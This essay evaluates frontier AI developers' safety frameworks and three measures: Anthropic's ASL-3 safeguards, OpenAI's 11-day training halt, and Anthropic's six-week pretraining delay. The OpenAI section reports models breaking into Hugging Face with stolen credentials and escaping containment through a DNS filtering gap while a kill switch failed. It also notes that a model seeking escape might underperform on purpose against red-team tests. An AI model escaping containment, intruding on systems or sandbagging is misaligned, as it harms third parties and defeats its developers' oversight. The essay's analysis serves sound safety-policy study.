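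In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This fits the stated harm, which comes from sudden acceleration. It also means AI could do much of the company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not replace the whole staff and progress did not speed up enough.

Anthropic has ambitious plans for this threshold. It wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programmes combined. It writes that it "will" do these things, but leaves the details to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that are "not hard commitments" and on which Anthropic grades its own progress.

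A public goal can be good evidence of intention, especially when the developer also publishes its progress. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. But a planned measure doesn't reduce risk until it is in place, so a reader should count a roadmap goal as a plan to take a precaution, not as a precaution already taken.

### From fixed levels to strong arguments

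Building regulations can require fire doors of a certain thickness, or they can require the architect to show that everyone could escape within three minutes. An inspector can check a door with a ruler, but thick doors may not help in a building with only one staircase. The escape-time rule suits any building, but somebody has to judge the architect's calculations.

Anthropic has moved from the first kind of rule towards the second. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. It now considers lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". It recommends instead that a developer make a "strong argument" that, for example, its model will not make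 individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

This brings the policy closer to part (b) of the good-reasons criterion. Like the gunners who stood to attention beside their trucks, a company could complete every item on a list without any reason to think the list still worked. A developer that has to argue that a catastrophe has not become more likely must at least discuss whether its safeguards help.

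A developer's reasons must be good by a standard other than its own. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic must get outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Another outside check, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that staff wrote the argument on time and sent it to the right people without judging the argument itself.

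Fixed levels also provide better evidence of a company's intentions. A company that lists its safeguards two years in advance commits itself before it knows how expensive or inconvenient they will be, and outsiders can see if one is missing. It is harder for them to notice when a company's argument has become weaker.

The old levels were less fixed than this suggests. Anthropic had already made its ASL-3 safeguards less specific in October 2024, and Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 policy had no standard for ASL-4 deployment safeguards. Anthropic also has not given up lists entirely, since it still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones.

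A developer could keep more of both advantages by publishing the findings that would defeat its argument. For example, it might write that the argument fails if outside testers find a universal jailbreak in less than 20 hours. It could then change its safeguards freely but would find it hard to explain away a failure.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is clearer about the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a danger most closely if the danger passes five tests:

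1. Someone can identify a causal path from the model to the harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The first test resembles the "route" line of the form in the first step. The second is more questionable, because a danger is no less serious when nobody can measure it. OpenAI partly allows for this by separately listing abilities that need more research, such as deliberately underperforming in tests.

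When a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI's staff write a report on how the harm could happen, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. Completing this report honestly would answer most of the questions in the procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, although a board committee oversees them.

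The clause about "Critical" models sounds stricter than it is. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had described the safeguards, even if it hadn't put them in place. The clause has to be read together with a separate one, which provides most of the protection by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

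OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer that postpones the hardest part of its plan may have to write it in a hurry, when a delay would be most expensive. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power, a rare figure for the overhead of a safety measure.

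In November 2026, OpenAI described stronger procedures. It had introduced safety cases, which in September it had treated as an aspiration. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI evaluates the safeguards at each stage as well as the model, which is what part (b) requires. But it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a reader can't tell which ones the group will see.

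OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. It covers risks where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Few clauses protect better against ritual, since the artillery would have stopped holding horses much sooner if the drill had stated that this was needed only while horses pulled the guns.

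### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "critical" capability levels, at which a model might contribute to severe harm, from "tracked" levels, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. DeepMind doesn't quantify "severe" or "significant". It defines the critical level for biological and similar weapons by how much a model helps in "reference scenarios", but doesn't describe those scenarios. This leaves readers little basis for disputing DeepMind's judgement.

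The clause on safety cases is stronger because it gives an internal body, which DeepMind does not name, the power to stop a release. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, DeepMind will release it only after that body has accepted a safety case and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The requirement does not apply to further development or use inside the company, where DeepMind relies on security measures to prevent theft.

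DeepMind is unusually open about the drawbacks of stronger security. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends security against criminals and insiders but not the highest levels, because these would slow innovation and defenders can use AI too. This kind of argument is reasonable, whether or not the conclusion is right. However, DeepMind also writes that it balances "safety with innovation" when it decides whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough, which combines the fourth and fifth steps. If DeepMind calls a risk acceptable, the public needs to know whether that is because the safeguard works well or because DeepMind considers the model valuable enough to release with a weak one.

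The table applies the five steps to one or two clauses from each developer's framework. It covers only what the developers wrote, not how well they carry it out.

| Clause | Stated harm | Intention | Uncertain and credible? | Reasons to think it works | Cost and new risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep filters at least as robust as the originals | Catastrophic weapons attack, no figure | Firm promise | Yes | Testable against the originals, but attackers improve | Exemptions for trusted users |
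| Anthropic: log and search all critical development work | Catastrophe caused by insiders or AI | Ambitious plan, with details in a non-binding roadmap | Yes | Plausible mechanism, no required catch rate | Not discussed in the clause |
| OpenAI: halt development of Critical models | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Costly promise, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard | Yes | A halt prevents more capable versions, but not theft of the existing model | Not discussed in the clause |
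| Google DeepMind: safety case before release at a critical misuse level | "Severe" harm, no figure | An unnamed internal body can refuse | Yes | The safety case must supply them | Weighed against innovation |

The fourth column is the least informative. Developers design thresholds around harms that are possible but uncertain, so almost any clause will satisfy the uncertainty criterion.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

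A competitor's unfiltered model makes a filter less useful. In the invented example from the fourth step, a third of the people the filter stops find equally good help elsewhere, and the filter reduces the yearly risk of an attack by 3 in 10,000. If nine tenths of them found help elsewhere, the reduction would be only 5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.45 in 10,000. A developer is therefore right to take competitors into account when it calculates a filter's effect.

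But every competitor can make the same calculation, as with pausing alone, so it matters what a framework allows a developer to do with the result. All three developers take competitors into account differently. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

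Google DeepMind has no separate procedure, but it includes other companies' models among the factors it considers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if similar models have the same level. These clauses don't require it to announce that a competitor's weakness affected its decision.

In 2025 Anthropic had a clause similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic now works the other way round, making some promises that apply only if its competitors are behind or are careful:

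- If it clearly leads with a model that can automate research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

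If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing risk, it must get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

OpenAI's conditions are the hardest to abuse secretly, but they permit a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose three developers block 99, 95 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. The first two could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than the third. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met. OpenAI also doesn't say when it would restore the original safeguards if the third developer improved.

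Anthropic's promises have the opposite weakness, because they may never take effect. They require strong evidence about competitors' models and safeguards. Companies often keep this information private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack it. DeepMind's approach is the easiest to use, and outsiders are least likely to notice when it is used.

Developers are stricter when they define their thresholds, because they use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares help with new weapons to a world with only the best models of 2023, and DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Fixed baselines matter because small increases can add up. If each of ten models is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first, even though no single release looks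 alarming. Once a model has crossed the threshold, however, the competitor clauses let developers use a moving baseline again.

### Studies that grade frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more then reviewed the results. Each score is between 0 and 100 percent, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

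| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clause from any company | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 percent. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It suggests that many low scores result from choice rather than ignorance, at least in governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, so it does not reflect the end of the commitment to pause.

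Small differences in total scores mean little. In the middle of the scale, the score for each criterion moves in steps of 25 points. If all the criteria had equal weight, one step would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three debatable judgements could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The choice of evidence affects the results even more. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20.

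This kind of grading covers the stated harm well. Stelling and colleagues check whether a company says how much harm it would tolerate and how that harm could happen. No company gave a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria also cover some signs of intention, such as whether a board can overrule executives and whether staff can report problems without retaliation.

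The grades capture less of part (b). Stelling and colleagues assess whether companies show that their safeguards are good enough, and the scores are low. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But as they explain, their method detects whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company that set a useless target could therefore score higher than one that set none.

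The factory with the dancing worker could score well on governance. It could put an executive in charge of the dance, report missed dances to the board, protect workers who complained that the dance was done carelessly, and hire an outside auditor to confirm that it took place every morning. It would lose marks for having no proof that dancing keeps solvent out of the blood, but that proof counts for only part of the total.

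The grades have no separate dimension for the uncertainty criterion or the drawbacks of safeguards, so a developer could score well with a filter that blocked half of all medical research. The grades are therefore most useful for finding missing clauses and noticing when a company weakens one. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress with a vaguer one, substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which it still uses.

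### Whose precaution is a legal duty?

The janitor in the second step carried a fire extinguisher only because her employer told her to, so the precaution was her employer's. Large AI developers are in a slightly different position under California's SB 53. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law requires these developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate the framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The janitor would be in a similar position if her employer made her write her own list of safety equipment and fined her whenever she came to work without something on it.

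The employer in this story has taken a precaution by making sure that there is a list and that the janitor follows it, but the janitor decides whether the list includes an extinguisher. Likewise, California's legislators are taking a precaution if they have good reason to think that publication and fines make catastrophes less likely, but developers still largely choose the safeguards. The fines also give developers a reason to promise less, because a developer can't violate a clause that only says what "we may" do.

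The European Union specifies more of the list. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires their frameworks to meet set criteria. If a company adopts a clause only to meet one of these criteria, the precaution comes from the EU rather than the company.

OpenAI's two frameworks help to separate the precautions it chose from those that legislators required. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California and the EU, and its lawyers oversee changes to it. This framework has no competitor clause, and it covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had removed manipulation from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 to handle it through other policies. If OpenAI would stop assessing manipulation in this way without those laws, the assessment is the legislators' precaution.

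With its safeguards against biological weapons, OpenAI looks more like the janitor who was ordered to carry a fire extinguisher but would have carried one anyway, because she had seen a colleague badly burned. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Williams and Freund write that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and Europe. OpenAI may therefore maintain these safeguards both because the law requires them and because it is worried about the danger.

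The White House Accord is a set of voluntary pledges by AI developers. Companies may sign such pledges to prevent a catastrophe, to discourage stricter laws, or both. Whether they keep the pledges when doing so becomes expensive will be better evidence of their reasons than the signatures.

Legal duties can make intention less important, because an indifferent company may maintain its safeguards to avoid a fine. They work less well when the company's plan is out of date, because a company that cares only about following the plan will keep the same safeguards after the danger has changed. OpenAI promises to assess its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months, but in August 2026 it went from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was in only three weeks.

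## Three AI safety measures judged by the criteria

A framework is only a plan, so we learn more by applying the procedure to something a developer has done. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in autumn 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model. Each measure required its developer to give something up, but none guards against everything people have claimed it does.

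### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced tighter protection for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had released every earlier model under its ASL-2 standard, which required training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against opportunistic theft. The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

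Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time required the higher standard if a model crossed a capability threshold, or if the company could not yet say that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had been preparing for some time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its safeguards report of the same month, explains that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but that the company expected models in the near future to come closer to the threshold.

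Anthropic says the safeguards are meant to prevent two harms. Someone could use the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without any filter. Anthropic is unusually clear about the filters' limits. They target long, start-to-finish help that people could not get without a language model. They are not meant to stop a trick that works on only one question, or to hide single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

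Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it intended to prevent these harms. It began work before it had to, and it did not apply the label to every model, releasing the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. A sceptic could still object to Anthropic's claim that it acted "proactively", because it had little choice under its own policy once it could not place Opus 4 safely below the threshold. But Anthropic had written that policy voluntarily. If any of its decisions was generous, it was the promise to treat doubt as a reason for stronger protection, which it kept in May 2025.

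The danger was credible but uncertain. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, news that TIME published early and then temporarily withdrew. This began what Anthropic later called a zone of ambiguity about what its models could do, and an attack was far from certain.

There are better reasons to think the filters work than to think the security does. Before the release, Anthropic tested its filters against determined attackers, and some got through. It therefore added ways to notice successful attacks and repair the damage: rewards for outsiders who report them, programs that search conversations afterwards, and information from partners who track threats. When Anthropic finds a new trick, it can generate many artificial variants and train a new filter on them. This ability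 to adapt matters more than blocking every attack in testing, because Anthropic expected people to keep finding new tricks.

Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls for protecting the weights. For example, two people must approve access, and company computers run only programs on an approved list. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. For illustration, suppose the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and security staff would notice anything leaving faster than 10 gigabytes an hour. A thief trying to stay unnoticed would need 200 hours, more than eight days, and could be caught at any point. The limit would not stop someone from taking a short file that describes how to train the model.

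This is a sensible mechanism, but Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough only over time. It also said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Good practice at other companies and a plausible mechanism are weaker evidence than a test in which skilled people try to steal the weights and fail.

The drawbacks were small at first. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and admitted that the filters might occasionally block a legitimate question. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. A measure taken under uncertainty should have a condition like this, for the same reason that Europe's ban on most beef hormones was provisional.

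Anthropic never had reason to use the condition, because its later models were more dangerous. It has since rebuilt the filters so they block far fewer harmless requests, and it still promises to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones.

The most serious criticism rests on Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its filters had had a gap for eleven months without anyone noticing. Critics already doubted voluntary promises, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the United States had no binding rules for such models in May 2025. The long unnoticed gap seems to prove them right. The best reply is that Anthropic found the gap itself, published it, and raised its estimate of the past risk. A company that kept the filters only for show would have had little reason to do any of this.

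The reply defends Anthropic's intention, but wherever the filters were missing, only the model's own refusals could stop users from getting a dangerous answer.

The filters were a genuine precaution against weapons misuse by people without expert training, and still are wherever they are running. The security controls were probably a precaution against theft, but the evidence for this is weaker. The laboratory trial that began that summer does not change this assessment, because nobody knew its result in May.

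Other evidence could change the verdict. If Anthropic's records showed that staff knew about the gap and left it open, the intention criterion would be in doubt for those months. If people with modest skills could get equally good help from a competitor's unfiltered model, the filters would still work as designed but would prevent very few attacks. For the weights, an independent attempt to steal them would be better evidence than another hundred controls.

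### OpenAI's 11-day halt

OpenAI stopped training because its AI had already broken into another company's systems. The AI company Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its data processing systems in July 2026. About a week later, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. The AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

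OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, citing this incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published August 18, 2026).

It happened again on September 20, when a research model still in training got out of its restricted environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A network that blocks ordinary web traffic may still let these lookups through, and the model found a way to use them. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

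OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later account. On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards.

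OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several barriers. According to OpenAI, teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact other AI agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room". IT之家 reports that it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that it is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch.

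Some of these measures respond to harm that had already occurred, and some guard against harm that had not:

| Measure | What had already happened | What had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the DNS gap | A model had escaped through it | – |
| The 11-day halt | The escape, and the failure of the kill switch | A more damaging escape while staff looked for other gaps |
| Training without live internet, behind several barriers | The incidents of July and September | An escape by a route nobody has found yet |
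| The Control Room | The failure of the kill switch | Grave damage by a model that nobody could stop in time |
| Models that try to break out | – | An escape that human testers would not have thought of |

Closing the gap was necessary, but it was not a precaution in Sandin's sense, because a model had already escaped through it and another escape was highly probable if OpenAI left it open and continued training. Like the restrictions on ship paint, the fix came after the damage, so it doesn't show foresight on OpenAI's part.

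The rest of the table has a better claim to count as precaution. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* notes that the incidents developers had reported since July had no significant consequences. Nobody had seen an escaped model do grave damage, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, but a model that can break into one company can plausibly break into another. The halt and the new rules can therefore be precautions against grave damage, even though they came too late to be precautions against escape.

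OpenAI had good reasons to think the halt would help, since a model that isn't running can't break out. But that protection ended on October 1, and any protection since then depends on what changed during the halt. Using strong models as testers is a good idea because they are at least as capable as the models OpenAI wants to contain. But a model with the goal of escaping might do badly on purpose, so a month without a successful breakout would be less reassuring than if humans had done the testing.

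The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the monitors took ten minutes to notice an escape and a manager took five more to decide. The model would then have 15 minutes and 35 seconds. Making the switch twice as fast would save 17.5 seconds, while halving the time to notice would save five minutes. Most of the value of the Control Room therefore depends on the monitoring.

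InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The new rules may move a risk to a later stage instead of removing it. A model that never had live internet access during training gets it later, when OpenAI's employees use it for their work and connect it to the company's messages and code. The barriers are then weaker, so OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour, which it has not yet observed under those conditions.

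The harshest criticism comes from California, which has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If his number is right, another small incident was almost certain, and a careful company would have stopped earlier.

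OpenAI can reply that it did stop twice and that it has since allowed outside scrutiny. It has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, who can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without political pressure.

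A company that cared mostly about growth might also stop for 11 days after its models had broken out and its kill switch had failed. Stopping before anything had gone badly wrong would tell us more about OpenAI, and one case comes close. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its own researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

The halt and the containment rules were thus a late response to escapes and a genuine precaution against something worse. The outside evaluators could change this verdict in either direction. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the safeguards would notice. If they wouldn't,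 the Control Room may not receive an order in time. Another escape through a similar gap would also count heavily against OpenAI, because it would suggest that staff fixed one gap without looking for others.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay of its next model had no such trigger. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining the model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the key paragraph, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that the delay was "primarily" meant to give the company time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted it.

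Daily Sabah reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others. It was also setting up highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal, and it promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

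Anthropic continued developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks developers should instead slow down enough to steer safely.

### A date that nobody can check

Anthropic announced the six-week delay 11 days after listing its shares on November 19, in an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that investors did not regard the delay as a cost, but concedes that some of the rise may have had another cause, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

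Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, the products that earn money arrived on time, including two new models ten days before the listing.

Others have raised similar doubts. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now use its computers for later stages of their training, as planned anyway. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already commented in September on Amodei's first essay on slowing down, remarking that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay the share offering.

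The best reply is in Anthropic's October 26 filing for the share offering, which Tech Trenches itself cites. In the section on risks to investors, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow the company down and cost it revenue. A false statement there can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic evidently made the decision at least five weeks before the essay, and first described it to investors, the people most likely to dislike it.

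This is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the occasion, though it may well have timed the announcement to fit. It doesn't show how long the delay actually was. An outside evaluator with access to internal schedules could quickly find out, and Amodei writes that such evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. But Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

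How far the delay set Anthropic back is also disputed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, is sympathetic to Anthropic but points out that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. Anthropic may therefore have given up less of its position than six weeks suggests. It had given up more in an earlier delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

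### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated how much the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods in December and use them in January.

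Calling the delay a ritual would be nearly fair if its stated harm were that dangerous capabilities arrive before society is ready for them. The delay would still contribute something, which is all that part (b) requires, but it would give society very little extra time to prepare.

Anthropic stated a different aim, which was to improve security and alignment for its next model. The relevant harms are therefore theft of the weights and the model acting against its developers' intentions. To judge whether the delay made theft less likely, we would have to examine any security work done in that time. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only what the delay gave up, so it is no evidence against the delay as a precaution against theft. If anything, it suggests that the delay had little downside.

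However, the six-week wait between November and January could improve Anthropic's security only through the work done during it. We therefore have to judge the delay and the work together, and the public has seen very little of that work. Moving more than 100 people is a plausible way to improve security, but it is evidence of effort rather than of results.

Better evidence would compare conditions before and after the delay. To test security, an outside team could try to steal a harmless file the same size as the weights, once under the November arrangements and once under the January ones. If the team succeeded the first time and failed the second, that would be good evidence for the delay, even if it barely slowed dangerous capabilities.

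Alignment is harder to test because the model that Anthropic would have trained in November does not exist. The company could instead train two small models, one with its old methods and one with its new ones, and give both to auditors who don't know which is which. The results might not carry over to a much larger model, but they would be more informative than Anthropic's report that it was satisfied.

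Six weeks of work might improve the next model's behaviour without bringing researchers noticeably closer to knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing this, and they want a much longer slowdown with international agreement. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

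The danger easily passes the third step. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU. The next model is almost certain to misbehave in some way too, but the same can't be said of theft of its weights or a catastrophe.

### The 14-day wait

The 14-day wait is meant to prevent a different harm, and the forecasters' figures are directly relevant to it. Amodei fears what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and people neither take part nor understand what is happening. He wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small trial of this idea.

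Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. These effects are far larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait applies to every new frontier model, whereas the delay happens only once. If Anthropic produced five such models, its researchers would spend a total of 70 days working with the previous model. They would not lose all of that time, since the previous model is also useful.

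For the proposed law, the forecasters' medians are about two months and three and a half to five months. The forecasters generously assume that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. All these figures come from a model with very wide ranges, so they provide the same kind of reason as expert judgement.

The wait is easier to evade than the delay. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, and decides for itself which work qualifies. A researcher doing exempt safety work, such as using the new model to find out why its predecessor ignored instructions, might discover a way to make the next model better at long tasks. Tech Trenches compares the wait to a written rule that a coding program can ignore, and prefers rules that software enforces. Anthropic could follow this advice by blocking the capabilities teams' access to a new model for 14 days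 and letting an evaluator read the logs.

Anthropic's delay is probably a precaution against theft and misalignment, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it worked. It offers almost no protection against dangerous capabilities arriving early. While it lasts, it is a modest precaution against runaway self-improvement. If the company starts training in January without publishing what it improved, or the standard it used to decide that the improvements were sufficient, it will be much harder to rebut the suspicion that the delay was a ritual. Test results from an outside team, or a second delay because the first was not enough, would be strong evidence that the precaution was genuine.

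| | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | OpenAI's halt and containment rules | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 22, 2025, and still in use | September 20 to October 1, 2026; rules still in force | Announced November 30, 2026 |
| Stated harm | Weapons misuse; theft of the weights | Further escapes; grave damage by an escaped model | Delay: theft and misalignment. Wait: runaway self-improvement |
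| Intention | Likely: early preparation and a promise kept | Likely, but under heavy public pressure | Likely: disclosed to investors in October, though the length is unverified |
| Uncertain and credible? | Yes | Grave damage yes; another escape was near certain without repairs | Yes |
| Reasons to think it works | Filters: tests. Security: mechanism and good practice | Halt: certain while it lasted. Rules: mechanism and internal tests | Delay: no public results yet. Wait: forecasts of two to four weeks |
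| Cost and new risks | Some computing power and blocked questions | 11 days; models first meet the internet at a later stage | At least six weeks in a close race |
| Strongest criticism | An eleven-month gap in the filters | It came after repeated incidents | The company sets and judges its own deadline |
| Verdict | Precaution, where the filters are running | Late response to escapes, precaution against worse | Precaution against theft and misalignment, effect unproven; negligible for slowing dangerous capabilities |
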